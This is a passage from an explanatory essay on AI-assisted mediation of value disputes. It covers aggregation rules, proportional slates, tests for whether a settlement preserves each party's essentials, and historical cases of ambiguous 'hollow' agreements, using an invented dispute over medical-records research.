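The *max-min rule*, one of the rules Bakker and colleagues tried, picks the candidate whose lowest score is highest. Its usual justification comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. In the records dispute, the candidates' lowest scores are 4, 2, 0 and 2, so the rule picks {p1, p3, r1, r2}. It picks the same settlement under either generator, because a good settlement only has to appear in the pool once.

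The rule also protects a single person, whom the veto core would largely ignore in a big group. This makes it easy to exploit, because a voter who gives 0 to everything except one favourite can dictate the result. Even honest scores may not be comparable, since two equally satisfied people can give a 3 and a 6. The rule would also lower 99 people from 9 to 3 to raise one person from 2 to 3. Like the veto core, it always returns a candidate, although a low winning score shows the mediator that somebody has lost badly.

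Blair and Larson built a word-by-word search on this rule and tested it by measuring the worst-off party's *perplexity*, which is high when that party's model gives the words of a text low probabilities. Their best search averaged 2.87, well below the 6.35 from choosing the best of four finished drafts and the 9.67 from a version of the Habermas Machine built on the same language model. The search was designed to improve the same quantity that the test measured, so these results don't show that people would prefer its statements.

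Blair and Larson also point out that looking several words ahead helps to avoid vagueness. If no next word suits everybody, a program that looks only one word ahead may pick one that commits nobody to anything. A longer search can find a qualification that makes an unwelcome opening acceptable. For instance, "Researchers may use every record" would alarm the privacy party unless it continued "but only through programs that return totals".

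### Returning several statements

Another way to avoid overriding a minority is to choose several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that produces a *slate*, a short list in which different statements represent different people. For *n* people and *k* statements, the process looks for a group of *n*/*k* people and a statement that makes the least satisfied member of that group as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest. With nine voters and room for three statements, three privacy campaigners who agree strongly can expect a statement of their own, whatever the other six think.

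Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the idea in a sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice*, by giving the slate a word limit. Each person in effect gets an equal share of the words. If ten people have 100 words, three of them can combine their shares for a 30-word statement. When nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would mislead readers, so the nine get 90% of the words.

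Boehmer and colleagues tried this on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6 for how well each person's assigned statement suited them, the averages ranged from 3.39 to 3.87. They ranged from 2.75 to 3.10 when GPT-4o was simply given everyone's text and asked for a proportional slate. GPT-4o also produced the scores, using a different prompt from the one that built the slates. The reviewers and residents did not rate the statements themselves.

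The approach needs many calls to a language model. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of calls by choosing a small representative set of simulated people, perhaps 10 out of 1,000, before any of them answers.

A slate guarantees a group some space but can still include a statement the group detests. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends Moulin's veto to sets of winners, so that groups can also limit how many of their least favourite candidates win.

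For the records dispute, a slate might include both the statement that outsiders should never read identifiable records and the statement that researchers should hold copies. That would accurately describe the disagreement, but a hospital can't follow both. A slate can serve as a policy only where different people can live under different rules. Elsewhere, it is more useful before drafting starts, because a model given only the majority's opinion is likely to fill the pool of candidates with variations on it.

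## Testing whether each party's essentials survived

Every method so far for choosing a settlement has depended on ratings or rankings, either given by the parties or predicted by a model. But a party can rate a text highly without noticing that it has lost something essential. The five tests below check for such losses more directly, and are listed from least to most resource-intensive.

| Test | What the tester finds out | What it takes |
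|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Whether the text implies each essential | A theorem prover or a language model |
| Reconstruction | Whether someone who has read only the text can tell what each party cared about | A few outside readers, then members of each party |
| Cases | Whether both sides think the text requires the same thing in concrete situations | Several readers from each party |
| Informed endorsement | Whether a party still approves after learning what it gave up, and again some weeks later | Two sessions with each party |
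| Trial | Whether the essentials hold when people use the arrangement | A hospital and several months |

Two invented settlements of the records dispute will serve as examples. The *vague sentence* reads: "Data shall be used responsibly and with respect for privacy." The *hospital rule* is longer:

> Any researcher, commercial or not, may send a program to the hospitals. Each hospital runs it on the full record of every patient who had not withdrawn when the study began, and releases only totals of ten or more. No outsider reads a record without the patient's consent, and no copy leaves the hospital.

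Suppose the research party has accepted r1′ as the version of r1 it cannot give up. This version covers every patient who had not withdrawn when a study started. The privacy party's essential is still p1, that no outsider reads an identifiable record without consent.

### Entailment

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Let B be the settlement, K a list of background facts and *e* an essential. The settlement passes if

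B ∪ K ⊨ *e*,

which means that B and K together entail *e*. To check this, a theorem prover adds the denial of *e* to B and K and looks for a contradiction. The tester must first make sure that B and K don't already contradict each other. In standard logic a contradiction entails everything, so a settlement that contradicted itself would pass for every essential of every party.

Entailment is a stricter test than consistency. The vague sentence is consistent with p1, but also with outsiders reading any record they like, as long as they do so responsibly. It entails neither p1 nor its denial, so it fails the test.

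The hospital rule does better, though a prover could misjudge it in two ways. First, the prover could wrongly report the loss of r2, the research party's wish that others can recheck results. The rule doesn't mention r2, and entails it only if K includes the fact that running the same program on the same records gives the same totals. Second, the prover could miss a real loss of p1, which passes because the rule contains it almost word for word. If a hospital hires a contractor whose engineers can read the records, p1 survives only if those engineers count as outsiders, and the rule doesn't define "outsiders".

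A language model can supply the background facts and read ordinary prose, but it works with a looser idea of entailment. Schapiro and colleagues use a common definition from language research, under which a text entails a statement if a person reading it would infer that the statement is most likely true. In a dispute, that inference depends on who is reading. A privacy campaigner might well infer p1 from "with respect for privacy", while a researcher might not. One precaution is to have the model describe a situation in which everyone obeys the text but the essential is still violated. If it finds a plausible one, the text needs revision.

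### How well models judge representation

Models can judge some properties of a text reliably. Ravi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade policy statements for specificity, from 0 for no clear stance to 3 for several connected parameters. Its grades matched those of human coders with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The comparison covered only 12 statements, which the coders had also used to refine their instructions, so this kappa probably overstates the agreement.

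Judging whether a text represents a particular person is harder. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on one of ten public questions, then rated a model's summary of other people's opinions, partly on how well it captured their own. When general-purpose models rated the same summaries from the same people's points of view, the correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. A small model trained on 3,600 of the human responses reached about 0.48. Some of the shortfall is noise, because only one person rated each item and people are not perfectly consistent. Still, a mediator who relied on any of these models would often be wrong about whether a party felt represented.

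The researchers then used their trained judge to check how well models' summaries covered minority opinions. For two of the questions, they asked 1,000 new people for an opinion and whether they thought it differed from most Americans' views. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality.

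People who feel outnumbered don't always hold unusual views, so the researchers also had a program pick out opinions with rare content. One person, for example, liked tariffs because they restarted conversations about race. The average gaps for these opinions were 0.03 and 0.04, although most of the people the program picked were not those who felt outnumbered. Randomly chosen groups showed a gap of 0.002 at most, so group size probably doesn't explain the effect. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the judge that measured it agrees only moderately with people.

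Comparing the overall meaning of a settlement with the parties' statements can miss such losses. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that summaries can suppress minority views even when they are similar in meaning to their sources. It also describes a remedy in which the model works out how common each opinion is before writing the summary. This can improve coverage in larger models but is less consistent in smaller ones. For a settlement with a short list of essentials, checking each one separately is simpler.

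### Reconstruction

If a settlement preserves what a party cares about most, a stranger should often be able to identify that concern by reading the settlement. Under Fauconnier and Turner's unpacking principle, people should similarly be able to reconstruct the inputs of a conceptual blend from the blend itself. To test a settlement, a tester can give it to people who know nothing about the dispute and ask them to write down each side's main concern. Members of each party then judge the answers.

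The *ideological Turing test* is one way to judge this. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question everyone for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. If they didn't pick Caplan, that would be a sign that he understood the liberal point of view.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) measured how well people can argue for the other side. They recruited 600 people from opposite sides of three British debates, over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three arguments for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the arguments, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people on the imitated side agreed with it at least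 as much as they agreed, on average, with arguments written by their own side. About 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

Comparing the imitations with genuine arguments changed the result. Under a simpler criterion, which required a rating of "agree" or "strongly agree", non-vegans imitating vegans passed 71% of the time and vegans imitating non-vegans only 32%. The gap arose because non-vegans were lukewarm about every argument, including those by other non-vegans, which they rated 4.49 out of 7 on average. When imitations were judged against genuine arguments, both groups passed 71% of the time. A mediator should likewise mix a stranger's account of the privacy party's concern with accounts by the party's own members, and see whether members agree with the stranger's account as much as with the others.

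A high score may reflect what readers already knew. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half of them were pretending. Another 746 people each read 16 of the statements and guessed which were real. They did no better than chance, even with statements presented as coming from their own party.

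The pretenders managed this from general knowledge, and a stranger reading the hospital rule could do the same. The test therefore needs a second group of readers who know only the topic. Suppose eight out of ten people who read the rule name p1 as the privacy party's main concern, but seven out of ten who know only that the dispute is about medical records name it too. Most of the score then comes from general knowledge about medical records, and the test has shown little about the rule.

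Noahpinion (2014) raises a different objection, asking what to conclude about someone who passes an ideological Turing test and then claims not to understand the ideology. This matters less for a settlement, because the tester wants to know what the text conveys, not how deeply the reader understands it. More seriously, a text can pass the test while overriding the party's demand, a limitation the unpacking principle shares.

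### Models as stand-ins for the parties

Using language models as the outside readers, or as the party members who judge them, would make reconstruction much cheaper. eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article about political bias in chatbots, reports that Anthropic has been training its Claude models since early 2024 to describe political views so accurately that people who hold them would agree with the descriptions. This skill is a drawback in an outside reader, because the model can describe what privacy campaigners want without relying on the settlement.

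The evidence on whether models can stand in for a party's members is mostly discouraging. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected public comments on regulations proposed by US federal agencies. For 558 of these rulemakings, they had models such as GPT-5 and Llama write comments and compared them with the real ones. The models imitated the style well, but only 18% to 30% of their points matched one that a real commenter had made.

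Models also agreed with some groups more often than with others. When GPT-5 and a real commenter addressed the same point, GPT-5 agreed with industry 68% of the time and with labour unions 61%. Most of the other models also agreed least with unions, and one agreed with them only 26% of the time. Unions' positions were fairly unpopular with other human commenters too, which explains part of the gap. Asking the models to write from the standpoints of seven kinds of stakeholder did not close the gap, and GPT-5's agreement with unions fell to 56%.

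The most worrying difference for testing essentials is that the models rarely opposed a proposal outright. About 30% of the points in human comments did so, compared with 5% of the models' points. GPT-5 mini recommended a modification 86% of the time, about twice as often as people did. A model playing the privacy party might therefore suggest amending a settlement that the real party would reject. Blair and Larson's method uses models in place of the parties throughout, so this weakness could affect the statements without showing up in the scores. Spangher and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

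*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Simulated lawmakers produced short bridging statements on 12 projects that went to a popular vote in Switzerland, and these generally covered more of the range of opinion within a party than the party's own press release did. But that range of opinion also came from the simulated lawmakers, and a press release is a weak baseline because a party usually writes one to present a single position.

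Models repeated inventions in KOMBINE, which suggests that a panel of them would not add much variety. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by models in 195 *New York Times* debates. It found that 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of models'.

### Ten cases

In the next test, the mediator briefly describes concrete situations to people from each party who will have to live with the settlement. These readers say separately whether its text allows each situation.

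The ten cases below and all the answers are invented to illustrate the method. In every case, the research party wants a yes and the privacy party wants a no. Cases on which the parties already agreed are left out because they would inflate the score.

| May this happen? | Vague sentence: privacy party's answer | Vague sentence: research party's answer | Hospital rule: privacy party's answer | Hospital rule: research party's answer |
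|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A researcher reads named records without consent | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2. A study counts patients who never answered a request for consent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A university keeps a copy of the records with the names removed | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4. A new study counts patients who withdrew last year | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5. A study already under way keeps counting a patient who withdraws today | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
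| 6. A hospital publishes a total of three patients in one village | No | No | No | No |
| 7. A second team receives the records to recheck a result | No | Yes | No | No |
| 8. A drug company's scientists send in a program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. A program searches psychiatric notes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10. A contractor's engineers read named records while running the programs | No | Yes | No | Yes |

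Under the vague sentence, the parties agree on what the text requires in only two of the ten cases, the village total and the drug company. Yet each party thinks its own view prevailed in nine. The privacy party believes it lost only on the drug company, and the research party believes it lost only on the village total. Because they want opposite answers, only one party can win each case, so their combined count of 18 wins exceeds the ten that are possible.

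The excess equals the number of cases in which they disagree about the text. If the parties think they have won *a* and *b* of *n* disputed cases, and there is no case that both think they have lost, then

disagreements = *a* + *b* − *n*.

With the vague sentence, each party thinks it won nine of the ten cases, so they disagree about 9 + 9 − 10 = 8 of them. Under the hospital rule, the privacy party thinks it won six cases and the research party thinks it won five, so they disagree about 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 case and agree on the other nine.

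Suppose the mediator skips the cases and only asks the parties how much they like each text. If they judge by how often they seem to have won, both give the vague sentence 9 out of 10, while the hospital rule gets a 6 and a 5. Both parties prefer the vague sentence, so the Schulze rule, the max-min rule and a simple average would all select it. Choosing by *endorsement*, a party's expressed approval of a text, would therefore produce a settlement that leaves eight of the ten disputes unresolved. The vague sentence is a *hollow blend*, a text that the parties endorse even though it fails to settle the cases they disagree about or drops an essential without their noticing.

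The mediator also has to check how the most important cases came out, because agreement about the text isn't enough. A rule that let anyone read anything would score ten out of ten for agreement while destroying p1. Both parties agree that the hospital rule forbids case 1, which concerns p1, and allows case 2, which concerns r1′. They agree on every other case except case 10, but that case also concerns p1, so the rule has not yet passed.

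A fairly simple repair is to specify in the rule that contractors count as outsiders. The research party could then say whether it still accepts the rule if only the hospitals' own staff may run the programs. The question of who counts as an outsider also arose with OpenSAFELY.

Ten cases can show that a text is very vague, but they are too few to show that it is good. Two people answering by coin toss would agree on nine or more of them only about 1% of the time, so the hospital rule's result would be hard to get by luck. But if a mediator drew ten cases at random and the parties agreed on all of them, they could still disagree on up to 26% of all possible cases, at the 95% confidence level. It is better to look for difficult cases on purpose. A language model can suggest hundreds, and each party can add the ones it fears most.

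It also helps to ask readers how sure they are. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that some researchers distinguish a reader's uncertainty about a text from disagreement between readers. An unsure reader will probably ask for clarification, but two readers who are confident of opposite answers have no reason to ask and may discover their disagreement only after signing.

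Models also disagree about how to apply vague rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had models apply written rules for AI behaviour to a range of scenarios. For several broad rules, including one that favours answers which "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed with the others in more than 85% of scenarios. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* also cites a study in which different executors of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. A mediator could use a panel of models to screen drafts before showing them to the parties. If the models disagree about a case, the text probably needs clarifying. Even if they agree, the parties may still read the text differently, because each has something to gain from its own reading.

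### Informed endorsement

Once both parties read a text the same way, the mediator can show each party what it has given up. Under the hospital rule, the privacy party would see that it lost cases 2, 5, 8 and 9: studies may count people who never replied to a request for consent, a patient cannot leave a study already under way, drug companies may send programs, and programs may search psychiatric notes. If the party still approves, its approval means much more than a rating of the whole text.

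There is no such list for the vague sentence, because the parties disagree about who lost. The mediator can instead show each party the other's answers. The privacy party would probably withdraw its approval if it learned that researchers think the sentence lets them read named records.

A statement can win high predicted support even when its writer doesn't know people's reasons. In the Agora study by Ravi and colleagues, some students could hear the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only the predicted support. Both groups raised that support to about 70% to 75%. The first group's statements scored higher for quality, 0.46 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the difference just missed statistical significance. One student who saw only the numbers described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself".

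People may also accept a decision because they respect how it came about. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 people on policies such as a higher minimum wage. Some used a display that let them hear others describe the experiences behind their views. This group rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust than the rest, even though everyone encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences.

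Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision *losers' consent*, and collective decisions depend on it. A mediator should welcome it too, but it is not evidence that the losers kept what they cared about most. The mediator should therefore ask separately whether the process was fair and whether the outcome leaves out anything the losing party could not give up.

Approval may fade as well. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue about divisive issues, either in writing or in a debate. Writing in favour of the opposing side greatly reduced people's hostility at first, but the effect had faded about two weeks later, while the reduction after a debate lasted. The experiment measured hostility, not approval of a settlement, but goodwill at the end of a mediation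 session could fade in the same way. Asking again after a few weeks takes little effort and gives the party's members time to talk to one another.

The person or model that explains the losses might also persuade the party not to mind them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark for separating beneficial from harmful influence by language models. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains that researchers compare how people's views change after talking to an AI with how they change in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue with one another. The changes tended to go in the same direction. This is reassuring about models' influence in general, but it doesn't show that a model would leave a particular party's essentials unchanged. A plain list of lost cases, without any argument for accepting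 them, is safer.

A mediator can't replace this step with a model's prediction of the party's reaction. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gave eight models real replies from online arguments and asked whether each reply would change the original poster's view. All eight models' predictions agreed only slightly with the posters' actual reactions.

### Trial in practice

Even an informed party can be wrong about how an arrangement will work, so the hospital rule might run in one hospital for six months before anyone adopts it more widely. The parties should decide beforehand how to measure each essential. For p1, they could count how often anyone outside the hospital opened a record. For r1′, they could check what share of the eligible records each program actually reached. If an old computer system left out 15% of those records, the research party would learn that it wasn't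 getting the coverage the text had promised.

A trial can easily miss rare events. If a hospital has a serious leak once every hundred years on average, a six-month trial in one hospital has about a 0.5% chance of including one. Staff may also be more careful while they know both parties are watching.

The trial itself could break an essential, and if an outsider reads a patient's record, that cannot be undone. A sensible trial would start with dummy data and then move on to patients who have agreed to take part. This second stage can test whether the hospital keeps outsiders away from the records, but it is a weak test of coverage, because people who consent often differ from those who don't. Testing r1′ requires a run on all eligible records. The parties should also set an end date, or the trial may become the settlement without anyone agreeing to it.

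### Whether anyone has validated the full set

Nobody appears to have run all five tests on the same value compromises, or to have checked whether passing them predicts that a settlement will last. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still lists as a research priority evaluation methods that measure the quality of deliberation instead of users' satisfaction. The studies of summaries, imitated arguments and public comments support parts of the procedure, but none tested whether a settlement kept the commitments that people had earlier said they would refuse to give up.

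To validate the tests properly, researchers would start with old settlements whose outcomes are known, including some that collapsed when a party discovered what it had lost. Testers who did not know the outcomes would apply the tests to the original texts. The tests would be useful if the settlements that failed them tended to be the ones that collapsed.

Spangher and colleagues built a collection that could supply some material for these tests. It contains 13.6 million claims from public comments, many of them linked to provisions in proposed and final regulations, so testers could trace what happened to a group's demands. The researchers estimate that agencies took wording directly from 11% of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26% of those matched to new ones. However, commenters don't usually state which demands are essential, and an agency can issue a regulation that they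 never accepted.

Until someone does this work, passing all five tests should count as weaker evidence than it would if their mistakes were independent. If each test independently missed 30% of hollow blends, only about 0.2% would pass all five. But if the same model judges entailment, plays the outside reader and writes the cases, a phrase that misleads it in one of these tests may mislead it in the other two.

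## Agreements that please everyone and settle nothing

Diplomats and constitution-writers produced hollow blends like "Data shall be used responsibly and with respect for privacy" long before machines did, sometimes on purpose. The records dispute could end in one in several ways:

| What makes the text hollow | Example | Why both parties might sign |
|---|---|---|
| A word has two readings | "No outsider reads an identifiable record." | Researchers think removing the names is enough, while the privacy party thinks a birth date and postcode still identify a patient |
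| The principle excludes nothing | "Hospitals shall balance privacy and progress." | Neither party can name an arrangement it forbids |
| One side's policy comes in the other's vocabulary | "To protect patients' dignity, accredited researchers shall hold the copies." | The privacy party recognises its concern, and the research party gets its copies |
| Nobody blocks the text, though few want it | Any of the above | Objecting would cost more than it would gain |

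The ambiguous word "identifiable" also appears in p1, the privacy party's own essential, so a text can be hollow even if it repeats exactly what a party asked for.

### Words with two readings

In November 1967, five months after Israel captured land from Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242. The English text calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel pointed out that the word "all" was missing and held that it could keep some of the land. Arab governments held that Israel had to leave all of it, and could cite the French version, "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from the occupied territories". The British diplomats who sponsored the text knew about the ambiguity, but a clearer text would have lost the support of one side or the other.

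Diplomats call this *constructive ambiguity*. It gave Egypt and Israel a common starting point, and under their 1979 peace treaty Israel withdrew from all of Sinai. Governments still disagree about what the resolution requires elsewhere.

Ambiguity is easier to defend when the parties admit to it. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China stated their positions in separate paragraphs. In its paragraph, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China, but does not say that it agrees. This wording let both governments postpone the question of Taiwan without pretending it was closed, and they opened embassies seven years later with it still unresolved.

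The parties to the records dispute could similarly agree for now that researchers never see names, write down that they still disagree about birth dates and postcodes, and set a date to return to the matter.

### Formulas that postpone a decision

Carl Schmitt, a German constitutional lawyer, gave the best-known account of such texts in *Constitutional Theory* (1928). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that the book applied his political theory to the constitution of the Weimar Republic. In a genuine compromise, he argued, the parties settle the matter by giving way to each other. In a *dilatory formulaic compromise*, they agree only to postpone the decision, and they look for wording that satisfies all their contradictory demands.

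One of his examples was schooling. In 1919, Catholics wanted separate schools for each denomination, while many socialists and liberals wanted children of all faiths taught together. Article 146 of the constitution made the common school the rule, but also let parents request a school of their own faith and required the authorities to respect parents' wishes as far as possible. A national law was to set the details, and until then Article 174 kept existing arrangements in force. Parliament tried several times to pass the law but never did.

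The delay let a new and unstable republic adopt a constitution within months, but it also favoured one side. Without the law, denominational schools stayed where they already existed, so their supporters had little reason to hurry. A postponement in the records dispute would work the same way. If researchers already hold copies, agreeing to discuss copies later favours them.

Schmitt's criticism of compromise is more useful than his politics. According to *Carl Schmitt's Multifaceted Rejection of Political Compromises*, he objected to compromise on many grounds and saw the Third Reich as a reversal because it had eliminated both compromise and pluralism. But a formula that postpones a decision is often better than letting the stronger side make it. The problem with a hollow agreement is that someone mistakes the postponement for a settlement.

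### Principles that exclude nothing

In 1987 a UN commission defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Mining companies and conservation groups have both adopted the phrase. It has helped bring them together for talks, but they can't use it to decide whether to open a particular mine.

Resolution 242 left two sides sure of opposite readings, whereas a principle this general leaves readers unsure. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* gives a way of separating the two. A reader answers two questions about each concrete case, whether the text permits it and whether the text prohibits it. The answers give a number *x*, which is 1 if the text only permits the case, 0 if it only prohibits it, and 0.5 if the reader answers no to both. If x̄ is the average over all readers, the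 disagreement about the case is

*d* = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

which runs from 0 to 1. It splits exactly into two parts:

*d* = (average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) over the readers) + 4 × (variance of *x* across the readers).

Suppose a researcher reads a record with a postcode but no name. The research party answers 1 under "No outsider reads an identifiable record", and the privacy party answers 0, so x̄ is 0.5 and *d* is 1, all of it from the variance. Both parties might answer 0.5 under "Hospitals shall balance privacy and progress". *d* is still 1, but the variance is zero and all of *d* comes from readers who can't tell how the sentence applies. The mediator has to get the parties to choose a reading of the first agreement, but the second has no readings to choose between until someone adds a rule.

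In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended agreements that leave deeper questions open, arguing that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because the species might yield a medicine, but both groups can support the same protection. Sunstein thought such agreements let people with limited time and deep differences live under common laws. They also make defeat easier to accept, because the losing side loses one decision without being told that its deepest convictions are wrong.

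Sunstein was mainly defending agreement on particular outcomes. He recognised that people also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it implies, and that constitutions often contain such principles. "Balance privacy and progress" is such a principle. A rule that hospitals release only totals of ten or more is the kind of agreement he favoured. A privacy campaigner may support it out of respect for patients, and a researcher because they would otherwise get no data, but both know what the hospital will do.

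Parties that agree without sharing reasons have no common principle to apply when a case comes up that nobody foresaw, such as a program that predicts which patients will develop dementia. They may have to negotiate again.

Whether an incomplete agreement is useful or a hollow blend therefore depends on whether it settles the practical cases and whether the parties know what it leaves open. The parties can check the cases by answering the same list separately. An agreement of the kind Sunstein favoured largely settles them. The Shanghai Communiqué left its main question unsettled, but both governments knew that. A text does harm when it leaves the cases unsettled and the parties believe otherwise, because they will stop negotiating and may spend money or give up rights relying on a promise that nobody made.

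### One side's policy in the other's words

A text can also be clear about what will happen and still mislead, if its wording suggests that the other side won. The speed-limit statement from Bakker and colleagues is a small example, since it responded to one participant's argument for lower limits with a lesson for drivers.

In Quebec's 1995 referendum, the government asked voters whether the province should become sovereign after offering Canada "a new economic and political partnership". Sovereignty was the separatists' policy, while partnership with Canada was what many of their opponents wanted to keep. The proposal failed by about one percentage point. As *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* recounts, the wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would have mandated, and Canada's Clarity Act now lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed question is clear enough.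 The separatists could not promise a partnership, even if they sincerely wanted one, because it depended on Canada's reply.

A mediator has to explain each party's concern in terms the other understands, so borrowed vocabulary isn't always a trick. One way to check whether an agreement protects a party's concern or only mentions it is to delete the reasons and read the operative part. For example, "To protect patients' dignity, accredited researchers shall hold the copies" becomes "accredited researchers shall hold the copies", and the privacy party can see that it has lost.

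### Passage without support

The texts so far at least won somebody's approval. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes if nobody blocks it, and so it can pass without anyone supporting it. van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model this with three responses: support, standing aside and veto. They set the value of standing aside at zero and compare the other two with it:

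- support is worth *h* − Δ
- a veto is worth −*h* − Δ − *c* − *b* − *βL*

Here *h* is how much a member favours the proposal (negative if the member opposes it), Δ is the cost of taking any public stance and *c* is the extra cost of vetoing. The member also values having some decision pass, by an amount *b*, and a veto forfeits that. *L* is the future cooperation that a veto would put at risk, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. With Δ = 0.5, *c* = 0.25, *b* = 0.5 and *βL* = 0.5, five members with different views respond like this:

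| Member's view (*h*) | Value of support | Value of a veto | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.75 | Supports |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −2.05 | Stands aside |
| −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.75 | Stands aside |
| −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.25 | Stands aside |
| −2.0 | −2.5 | 0.25 | Vetoes |

The three members who stand aside do so for different reasons. One mildly likes the proposal but sees no point in saying so, and another dislikes it but would gain nothing by blocking it. The third, at −1.5, would gain from blocking it today and holds back only to protect future cooperation. If the member at −2 leaves the room, the proposal passes and the minutes record a consensus.

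We can learn very little from a record of agreement alone. Van Elteren and Kleshnina calculate how much more we could learn if members' responses were also recorded. Suppose a body passed 40 decisions, and its minutes show that somebody stood aside on 6 and that everybody actively supported 10. At least one member then stood aside on between 6 and 30 of the decisions, or 15% to 75%. If the minutes don't record responses, the share could be anything from zero to 100%.

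A proposer who expects a veto can also ask for less. Suppose proposals are scored from 0 to 1 by how much they demand. If three members would veto anything above 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, the most demanding proposal that can pass scores 0.2, however many members want more. The Glasgow climate conference did something similar when it softened its language on coal before adopting the text, although several delegations remained dissatisfied.

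This flexibility has a less obvious drawback. Suppose two members take turns proposing. A proposal of strength *x* gives its proposer *x* and takes *x* from the other member, who loses 0.5 by vetoing it. Each values the next round at 0.8 of the present one. They could sustain proposals as strong as 0.5 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9 if a veto meant that they would pass only empty texts from then on. But once that punishment began, the proposer could do better with a proposal of 0.5, which the other would let through. Neither member should therefore believe the threat, though they can still agree on weaker proposals of 0.5. van Elteren and Kleshnina show that limiting which proposals members may make can make the threat credible again. Their model contains no mediator, but a language model that can supply a milder draft in seconds would have the opposite effect, making agreements easier to reach but less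 demanding.

They also trained pairs of simple learning programs on a related game for two million rounds. In one setting, 95.1% of the final rounds ended in agreement, but only 0.3% of the pairs had learned rules that neither program could gain by breaking in any situation. That share rose to between 38% and 39% when the programs started with more optimistic estimates, so the gap depends heavily on the setup, but frequent agreement was still a poor sign of a stable arrangement.

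### Agreement in Antarctica

The states that govern Antarctica decide by consensus. Van Elteren and Kleshnina used these states' records to see what such a body agrees on. Of 1,595 working papers submitted to the annual treaty meetings since 1991, they could classify 366 as proposals to revise an existing arrangement or create a new one. Members adopted 80% of the revisions (220 of 276) at the meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38% of the proposals for new arrangements.

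The gap is probably smaller than it looks. It falls from 42 percentage points to 28 after adjusting for the period, the subject and how a paper reached the agenda. Many revisions are also routine, because the rules require members to review their management plans on a schedule. New proposals often pass later. Among those with enough follow-up, 83% led to an adopted text within two meetings, compared with 97% of revisions, and that difference could be due to chance under some ways of coding the papers. Van Elteren and Kleshnina noticed the pattern in the records before they measured it, so it illustrates their model but doesn't test it.

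The emperor penguin shows how the two results can coexist. In 2022 every member of the environmental committee but one supported special protection for the species, but the proposal stalled. In 2025 China, which opposed special protection, co-proposed a revised plan for protecting one colony, at Amanda Bay, and it passed. The old plan usually stays in force if a revision fails, but when a new protection fails there is nothing in its place, and a single member who is content with that can block it.

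Outright refusal is rare in the minutes, which record non-agreement on only 7% of the new proposals. Members deferred or referred 30% and agreed on another 24% without adopting a formal text. Even adoption may change little. Members adopted measures on tourism insurance in 2004, environmental liability in 2005 and the landing of cruise passengers in 2009. All three would count as successes in a tally of adopted texts, but none has entered into force.

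### Why selecting for approval could produce hollow texts

The Habermas Machine picks its statements by predicting how people will rank them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that the resulting approval shows only that a model can find framings that people with different starting positions rate highly. Whether this is a fault depends on why people rate a framing highly.

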